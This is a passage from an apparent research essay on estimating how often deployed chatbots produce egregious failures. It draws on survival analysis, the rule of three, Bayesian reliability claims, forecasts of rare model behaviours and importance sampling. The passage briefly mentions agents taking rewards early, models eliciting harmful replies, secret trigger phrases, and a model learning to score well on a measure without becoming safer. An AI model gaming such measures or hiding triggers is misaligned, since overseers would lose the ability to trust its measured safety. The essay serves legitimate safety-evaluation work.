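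That is good evidence against reading the Weibull fits as agents becoming safer while they work, but weaker evidence that their hazards rise. In the newer dataset, the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that a long task begins like a short one. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, the results would look like a rising hazard. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to find out.

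### How far these events are from egregious failures

None of these studies timed egregious failures in an ordinary chatbot service. The next table puts the first failures they recorded on a common scale, using estimates from the published figures.

| Study | Event | First failures per 100,000 turns, steps or tries | Distance from an egregious chatbot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A correct answer became a wrong one | 9,600 | Very far, since most such errors are harmless |
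| Bogdanov and colleagues | An agent took a reward early | 1,000 | Very far, since the rules allowed it |
| Topol, Llama 3.2 | The model helped with a harmful request | 1,100 | Close for the worst requests, but each attack was a single repeated message |
| Cheng and colleagues, planned escalation | The chatbot crossed a therapeutic boundary | 8,300 | Far for false reassurance, very close for endorsing self-harm |
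| *TAF-MED* | The model gave unsafe medical guidance | 34,000 | Close if the advice could seriously injure someone |

METR's data have no equivalent rate, and failing to finish a software task is far from an egregious failure. OpenAI's rate for unsafe self-harm replies in ChatGPT was 3.7 per 100,000 turns, so the events in the table were about 270 to 9,000 times as common as those replies. An operator could draw a survival curve for failures that rare, but would need about 800,000 turns to observe 30 of them.

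Assessors can check how much their conclusions depend on the severity threshold by drawing a survival curve for each of several thresholds from the same conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) did this for a safety-training method in dialogues of up to ten turns. It scored replies from −3 to 3 and counted anything below 2 as a failure, so even a reply that scored 1 failed. The trained models lasted longer before failing than the original ones, and they still did when the researchers changed the threshold. A curve for egregious replies would have the fewest failures and therefore the widest uncertainty.

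A single conversation may also be too short a unit. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides by users who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months, though the reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. To measure the time to harm of that kind, an analyst would have to count from a person's first use of the chatbot and include all of that person's conversations.

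## What does a long run without failure show?

Estimating a survival curve requires observed failures, but a good chatbot may run for weeks without an egregious one. That clean record can make high failure rates implausible, but it can't prove that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If each conversation independently has the same chance p of an egregious failure, the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

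(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin gives the same figures for industrial software, where supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses requires 3,000 uses without a failure at 95 percent confidence and 4,600 at 99 percent.

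The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of this length would be free of failures less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

To support a failure rate of one in 10 million conversations, an operator needs about 30 million conversations with no detected failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, the observed rate is half the true rate, so the operator needs 60 million. In general, the operator needs 3/(ps) conversations, where p is the failure rate to be supported and s is the share of failures the grader catches.

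False alarms add work too. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, 30 million five-turn conversations will produce about 15,000 false flags, and someone has to dismiss each one before the run counts as clean.

A chatbot has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10 million, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 30 million conversations without a failure. At one in 100 million, the chance is 74 percent. The operator could instead plan a longer test that allows one or two failures. The 3 in the rule then becomes 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two, so the test would need 47 million or 63 million conversations.

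The rule also explains a figure from OpenAI's work with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll note that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. That rate is 3 divided by 100,000. A misbehaviour that never appeared in such a test could still happen 750 times a day on a service with 25 million turns a day.

Williams and colleagues also use a threshold of about 0.003 percent, for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, but the match is a coincidence. For their sample of about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give 0.0004 percent. They set a higher threshold because they assumed they would reliably find a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, a misbehaviour has to occur about 20 times on average, instead of three,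 and 20 in 700,000 is about 0.003 percent.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

An operator may care more about how much longer a system will run without failure than about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini estimate this using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. They assume that the rate λ is constant but unknown, and treat every value of λ as equally likely at the start to represent ignorance.

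After a clean period t₀, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. If λ were known, the chance of surviving a further time t would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible values of λ gives

P(no failure for a further time t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t + t₀), with the integral running from 0 to infinity

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A chatbot that has run for 30 days without an egregious failure therefore has even odds of lasting another 30. It has an 81 percent chance of lasting another week and about an 8 percent chance of lasting another year. An assessor would have to observe a billion hours without an egregious failure before giving even odds of another billion.

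This survival curve has a median, t₀, but no finite mean. The mean is the area under the curve, and the area up to a time limit L is t₀ × ln(1 + L/t₀), which grows without bound as L increases. The table shows the average wait after 30 clean days for different limits, counting any longer wait as equal to the limit.

| Limit | Average further wait |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 77 days |
| 10 years | 144 days |
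| 100 years | 213 days |
| None | Infinite |

The mean time to failure is infinite because a clean record can't rule out extremely low failure rates, and the enormous waits they imply dominate the calculation. If the 30 days had included one failure, the same method would give a mean of 30 days. This sensitivity to a single failure is a good reason not to report a mean from a record with few or no failures. The median and the chance of getting through the next month without a failure change much less.

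Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is rather unrealistic. It makes a rate between 100 and 101 failures an hour as likely as one between 0 and 1, which few engineers would believe of a product they were about to release. A different assumption would change the odds somewhat, but they argue that it couldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability people want and the reliability a test can show.

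### A century of testing

Butler and Finelli describe an aircraft control system whose probability of failure must stay below one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, but the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even after that wait, one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the mean time to failure.

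Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. A flight computer has to handle 360,000 inputs correctly in ten hours. A system with one input a month will usually receive none in that time, so it can meet the same requirement with a much higher chance of failure per input. The table gives their expected test times if each test takes a tenth of a second.

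| Inputs received in normal use | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They warn that these times are optimistic. Slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and checking whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it.

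Chatbots partly fit the exception. An operator can run thousands of conversations in parallel, and a service with 5 million conversations a day will have 30 million in six days. A developer could also generate many conversations before launch by replaying old ones with the new model, but the replay has to be big enough. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 percent).

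In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper after 20 years and observe that faster, cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible for conventional software too. The main doubts now are whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

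A grader decides whether a chatbot has failed, and a longer test does not correct the grader's blind spots. Suppose an assessor thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to fail once in a million conversations, and sees a 5 percent chance that the grader can't recognize the failure. After 30 million conversations with no recorded failure, the probability that the chatbot is unsafe is still about 4.8 percent, and it remains the same after 30 billion.

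The test conversations also have to resemble future ones. Ladkin describes a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of testing with normal GPS reception would have revealed this. If a chatbot test leaves out 1 percent of the traffic, and one in 10,000 of the omitted conversations goes egregiously wrong, the overall failure rate is at least one in a million. That is ten times the bound that 30 million clean conversations would seem to support.

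A model may also be replaced before it has run long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. The data that Williams and colleagues used span four successive models in about eight months. A model in use for two months at 5 million conversations a day would have 300 million conversations. If none of them contained a failure, that would support a failure rate of at most one in 100 million, but only by the day the company replaced the model. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take 600 days at that volume, or less on a larger service.

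### Fixing failures along the way

Developers usually fix the failures they know about, so they may want a reliability estimate that takes the fixes into account. Reliability growth models do this for conventional software. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and start again. If the gaps between failures get longer, the model uses the trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

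Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. The table gives four of their ten rows, with times in seconds of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Test time divided by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70.5 |

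The program improved, but with diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

Some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them helps less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. In the first product listed, these rare faults made up 34 percent of all faults but would cause less than 1 percent of failures. The 0.7 percent of faults that cause failures most often would account for about 42 percent of failures.

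The operator of a popular chatbot can fix every failure that users often run into and still have many rare ones that somebody will eventually encounter.

Extrapolating from a falling failure rate doesn't remove the need for very long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

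Littlewood points out that a fix could also increase the failure rate by any amount, and the program's earlier history gives no evidence of whether the latest fix did so. For critical software, he therefore recommends treating the fixed program as new and counting only the failure-free use since the fix.

Say a chatbot has 20 million clean conversations and then an egregious failure. The developer fixes the problem, and 10 million more clean conversations follow. Under Littlewood's rule, only the last 10 million count, and they support a failure rate of about one in 3.3 million. If the fix had no effect, the full record of one failure in 30 million would support about one in 6.3 million. Restarting the count gives the weaker claim because it allows for the fix having made the chatbot worse.

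An operator who deleted every failure from the record once it had been dealt with would always have a perfect record, however unreliable the chatbot was. Deleting this failure and claiming 30 million clean conversations would therefore not show that the chatbot is reliable.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. A new filter that only blocks replies probably can't create many new egregious ones, so most of the earlier record should still apply. Retraining is riskier because training that stops one bad reply may alter the replies to millions of unrelated messages. A language model has no separate line of code for each mistake, so it is much harder to argue that a fix changed nothing else. Restarting the record from zero seems reasonable after retraining.

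### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars raise the same problem, with deaths as the failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Their formula is the exact version of the rule of three:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level and R is the chance of completing one mile without a death. With C at 95 percent, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

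Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock found that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. At the death rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. It also reported that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

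The total is very close to 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's announcement gives no separate count of deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three deaths over that distance. If its cars had been involved in one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger because they are more common, so a large reduction shows up in fewer miles.

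Waymo's record also covers only some kinds of driving. Its cars operate on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes every road in the country. Waymo probably also accumulated the miles with more than one version of its software, since its driving system is now in its sixth generation.

Kalra and Paddock were largely right that companies could not drive enough miles before putting the cars on sale. Waymo reached its total by operating a commercial service. A popular chatbot accumulates comparable evidence in days instead of years, but an egregious reply is much easier to overlook than a fatal crash.

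### Starting from a strong belief

All these tests are so long because the assessor starts with no idea how reliable the system is. In practice, engineers know a lot about a product before they test it, so one reply to the pessimists is that a shorter test may be enough when there is other good evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but show how strong the other evidence has to be. They imagine an assessor who wants to claim a 50 percent chance of a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 failure-free hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must have put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

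Such beliefs are hard to write down in full. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask the assessor for just one statement: a confidence of 1 − x that the chance of failure is no higher than y. They then make the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it. If the assessor is right, the chance is exactly y, and if not, the system always fails. The chance that the next use fails is therefore at most

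x + y − xy

An assessor who is 99 percent confident in a failure rate of 0.0005 can claim a rate no better than about 0.0105, because the remaining 1 percent of doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails. Fifty clean uses improve the claim to 0.000573. A system that always fails can't produce even one clean use, so a short test eliminates the worst possibilities.

The next table applies the method to a chatbot. Before any testing, the assessor is 99 percent confident that at most one conversation in 10 million fails.

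| Clean conversations | Rule of three | Conservative claim with the prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bound | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9.6 million |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The rule of three gives a 95 percent bound on the failure rate, while the last column gives the highest probability that the next conversation fails, averaged over the assessor's remaining doubt. Even so, a million failure-free conversations support almost the whole claim, whereas the rule of three would require 30 million.

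The conservative claim never gets better than one in 10 million, however long the clean run, unless the assessor also thought that the system might be perfect. That belief can be sensible for a simple program with a partial mathematical proof, but it is much harder to hold about a language model that draws its words at random and accepts any message. Bishop and colleagues also assume a perfect judge of failures and a representative test, and chatbot operators have neither.

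The biggest difficulty is justifying the 99 percent. A developer might point out that its previous models all met the target. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and all n products made with it have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful models, that chance is 83 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 98 successful models, with good evidence that each one had met the target.

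This is probably too harsh, because a developer has evidence about a new model besides the success of earlier ones. The developer may have made only small changes, for instance, or tested the model heavily on the worst kinds of request. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and measuring the similarity of two language models is no easier.

The British nuclear industry faced this problem in the early 1990s with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, even though it included extensive analysis of the code. The regulators eventually accepted one failure in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware backup system could provide more of the required reliability.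 Representative testing after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

A backup can also make a claim of high reliability easier to support. Littlewood considers a main system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a simple backup with a 99 percent chance of being perfect. If the backup's perfection is independent of the main system's failures, both fail together at most once in a million demands. Testing could support the main system's failure rate, and analysis of the backup's simple design might support the 99 percent figure. A chatbot's usual backup is a filter that is also a language model, and nobody could reasonably claim a 99 percent chance that such a filter is perfect. The argument would suit a service that always answers questions on certain topics with text written by people, as long as a simple rule can recognize those topics.

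## Can rare failures be forecast from smaller tests?

A test with no failures can still show how close a chatbot came to failing. Under the rule of three, 1,000 clean replies support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 333, because the rule treats all clean replies alike. Suppose one model had a 1 percent chance of giving an egregious reply to one of the test prompts, while another model's highest chance on any prompt was one in a billion. Both would probably pass the test, although the first is clearly more dangerous.

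### Measuring a near miss

The simplest way to estimate a prompt's elicitation probability is to send it many times and count the bad replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next fragment of text. When it instead generated 10,000 replies to each request by random sampling, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

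Some of those answers may have been misgraded, since grading errors add up over so many tries. A grader that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 also makes it impossible to measure elicitation probabilities much lower than that.

Evaluators can calculate the probability of a particular reply from its token probabilities, without a grader or repeated trials. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model generates one by one, and multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of that exact reply, however small. A reply of 20 tokens with a 50 percent chance each has a probability of about one in a million. But this calculation covers only one wording, and a model can usually give the same dangerous answer in many others.

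### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast failures among many more prompts. The method, developed mostly at Anthropic, has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the future prompts, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier prompts have higher scores.
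3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about two in 1,000 as high as the runner-up.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

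Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means that the exponent shrinks toward zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts, here by a third, from −6 to −4. This keeps the forecast probability below 100 percent. If we instead multiplied the probability by 100 for every tenfold increase, it would reach 100 percent at 100,000 prompts and then exceed it.

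| Number of prompts | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

This example uses two points for simplicity, but the real method fits ten. The forecast is sensitive to the values of these points. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had been about a third as likely to cause a failure, the forecast for a million prompts would be 1.3 percent, and if it had been three times as likely, 20 percent.

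Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the way language models' prediction errors shrink as training continues. That makes the choice plausible, but whether the line fits a particular chatbot has to be tested.

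The same line gives three forecasts:

- **Worst-prompt risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, it is 6.5 percent for a million prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 50 percent, the example gives one prompt in 2.4 billion.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million prompts, it is about 74 percent.

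Aggregate risk is the most useful of these for estimating a service's time to first failure. In the example, the line implies about 1.3 failures per million prompts, so the mean time to first failure is roughly 750,000 prompts. Blocking the ten riskiest prompts in a million would prevent less than a third of the failures, because hundreds of others each have a small chance of causing one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

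Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-prompt risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, including the many that are very unlikely to cause a failure.

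| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 20-fold | 330-fold |

(These are averages on a logarithmic scale. The aggregate-risk figures are for tests of 1,000 prompts.)

The worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the error, but part of it is unavoidable because the riskiest prompt in any batch depends on luck.

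Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst-prompt risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal forecast.

Most of these tests forecast the probability of one specified reply, not of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In cases where no test prompt had more than a 50 percent chance of eliciting such a reply but a later prompt did, the researchers' forecasts predicted this 75 percent of the time. Counting keywords is closer to what an operator needs, although a harmless reply can also contain a keyword. A 50 percent chance of a bad reply is also far higher than the one-in-a-million risks that make long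 tests necessary.

An independent test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* gave less encouraging results. They used about 86,000 real WildChat prompts that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

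Those figures come from tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as in Jones and colleagues' smallest tests. They are also larger than the typical error because they come from each model's worst size. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 later ones, Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in the other direction, with forecasts too high on average for four of five measures, including toxicity.

### When the line bends

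Forecasts can be too high if the scores level off near an upper limit that the test prompts did not reach. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect this happened with some of the WildChat measures, but their checks were inconclusive. Fitting only the ten highest scores also tends to make forecasts slightly too high, even if the true tail is perfectly straight. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

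More worryingly, the small test may miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that gets an egregious reply half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the fitted line would still forecast 1.3 failures in a million prompts, when the true average would be about 51. No method of fitting the line could correct this, because the test contains no information about those prompts.

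Changes in traffic also cause forecast errors. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the later prompts contained other types. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts came from the same source before and after release, and their simulated attackers, unlike real attackers, did not learn from refusals.

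Even with unchanged traffic, nobody has checked these forecasts at the scale of a popular chatbot. Jones and colleagues' deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests. For a service with 25 million turns a day, a forecast from a 1,000-prompt test would have to extrapolate to 25,000 times as many prompts to cover the first day. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but the additional prompts could include many kinds that never appeared in the test.

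An operator can check the line as traffic arrives, and Jones and colleagues propose using the method for monitoring. In the example, the riskiest of the first 10,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent. It could range from 0.04 to 4 percent by chance, but a value of 30 percent would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained a small model to make its highest scores follow the line, while discouraging changes that made it riskier. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts produced models that mostly replied with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the error about threefold. This kind of training could be useful, but a model might learn to score well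 on the chosen measure without becoming safer in other respects.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Forecasting from very small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation if repeated sampling is the only way to measure them. Seeing ten failures from a prompt that fails once in a million tries takes about 10 million replies, and the test may have 1,000 prompts. Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

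Angell and colleagues apply it to a model's replies. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, draw replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = average of [P(reply from original) / P(reply from unsafe version)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

Suppose the unsafe version answers a request harmfully half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. In 500 samples, about 250 replies would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one.

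In Angell and colleagues' experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to match its results. The estimate is correct on average, but it can easily be too low in practice if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Creating the unsafe version requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use the method on most commercial chatbots. The experiments covered only single-turn conversations.

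The method also showed that wording can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most effective rewrite raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. This is an extreme case, the highest of 25, but it shows that a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of how the model will respond when other users word the same question differently.

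They then used the estimates for 30 percent of these rewrites to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent, with good results. This is easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first and the random split probably put rewrites of most of the same requests in both groups.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) apply importance sampling to prompts instead of replies. They call the general problem low-probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a particular output is, given a precise description of the inputs. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values by running small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

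Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make a chosen output more likely, and weight the results by how common those inputs are. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the output.

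Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But activation extrapolation could be useful when a failure has a trigger that is almost impossible to find, such as a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave. Its weakness is that it assumes the two parts vary independently. The experiments were also very different from a chatbot giving an egregious reply, as the models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and each output was a single token.

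Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because the search never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the known true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. An operator forecasting egregious failures might reasonably prefer a method with that tendency.

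Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the same idea on commercial models without access to their weights. They estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens in response to a nonsense prompt. A tenth of random prompts led to at least 492 tokens. The researchers varied those prompts, keeping only variations that also reached 492, and a tenth of the new set reached 1,022. Repeating this gave a threshold of 2,243, and 23.3 percent of the last set reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

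0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 ≈ 0.00023

This took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such reply in that many. The result applies only to the artificial prompts, and changing how the researchers generated them changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Splitting also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Length rises gradually, but a refusal to help with a weapon gives little indication of how close the model came to helping.

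Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated in a few places. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found this in school-level maths problems whose names and numbers could be swapped. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values led to failures and sampling them more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling, which would take 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent. But they had to find some failures before they could learn which values to sample more often, and they left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare.

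Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations of chatbot deployments use stratified sampling to catch very rare failures. The operator divides traffic into groups, tests the risky ones more heavily, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic.

Suppose 1 percent of conversations involve a personal crisis, and one in 10,000 of these goes egregiously wrong. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 10,000 crisis conversations and one failure. If the operator instead tests 500,000 crisis conversations and 500,000 others, about 50 of the crisis conversations will fail. Crisis conversations therefore add 0.01 × 50/500,000, or one failure per million conversations, to the overall rate. This estimate is fairly precise because it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

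But the operator has also halved the testing of everything else. If the other 500,000 conversations contain no failures, the rule of three allows up to six failures per million among them, compared with about three per million for the random sample. The uncertainty about supposedly safe conversations is therefore several times larger than the known risk from crisis conversations. Stratified sampling measures suspected failures well, but it can make unexpected ones harder to rule out.

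## What do failure rates leave out when one output could be catastrophic?

Even a perfect forecast of how often a chatbot will fail would not show how much harm the failures will do. If a vile insult and a working weapon recipe both count as egregious, each adds one to the number of failures.

### Two chatbots with the same failure rate

Suppose a rude chatbot and a dangerous chatbot each hold 5 million conversations a day and produce one egregious reply per 10 million conversations. Both fail every two days on average, or about 183 times a year. The rude chatbot's failures are all insults, which cost its operator $100 each in apologies and refunds. One in 1,000 of the dangerous chatbot's failures helps somebody carry out an attack that kills 100 people, and the rest are also insults. If we count each death as a $10 million loss, the attack costs $1 billion.

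*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes a model for such cases from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. With λ failures a year, of which a share q are catastrophic, the expected loss per year is

λ × [(1 − q) × c + q × C]

where c is the cost of an ordinary failure and C the cost of a catastrophic one. This gives about $18,000 a year for the rude chatbot and $183 million for the dangerous one, although they have the same mean time between failures. The next table changes one input at a time for the dangerous chatbot.

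| Change | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $183 million |
| Failures are 15% more common | $210 million |
| Each insult costs ten times as much | $183 million |
| One failure in 100 is catastrophic | $1.8 billion |
| One failure in 10,000 is catastrophic | $18 million |

The expected loss depends almost entirely on q and C, which are the hardest inputs to estimate. After a year with 183 failures, the operator would know the failure rate to within about 15 percent. But the average wait for the first catastrophe is five and a half years, so there is an 83 percent chance that the dangerous chatbot's first-year log contains only insults, like the rude chatbot's. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year, so the expected annual loss could be anywhere from $18,000 to $3 billion.

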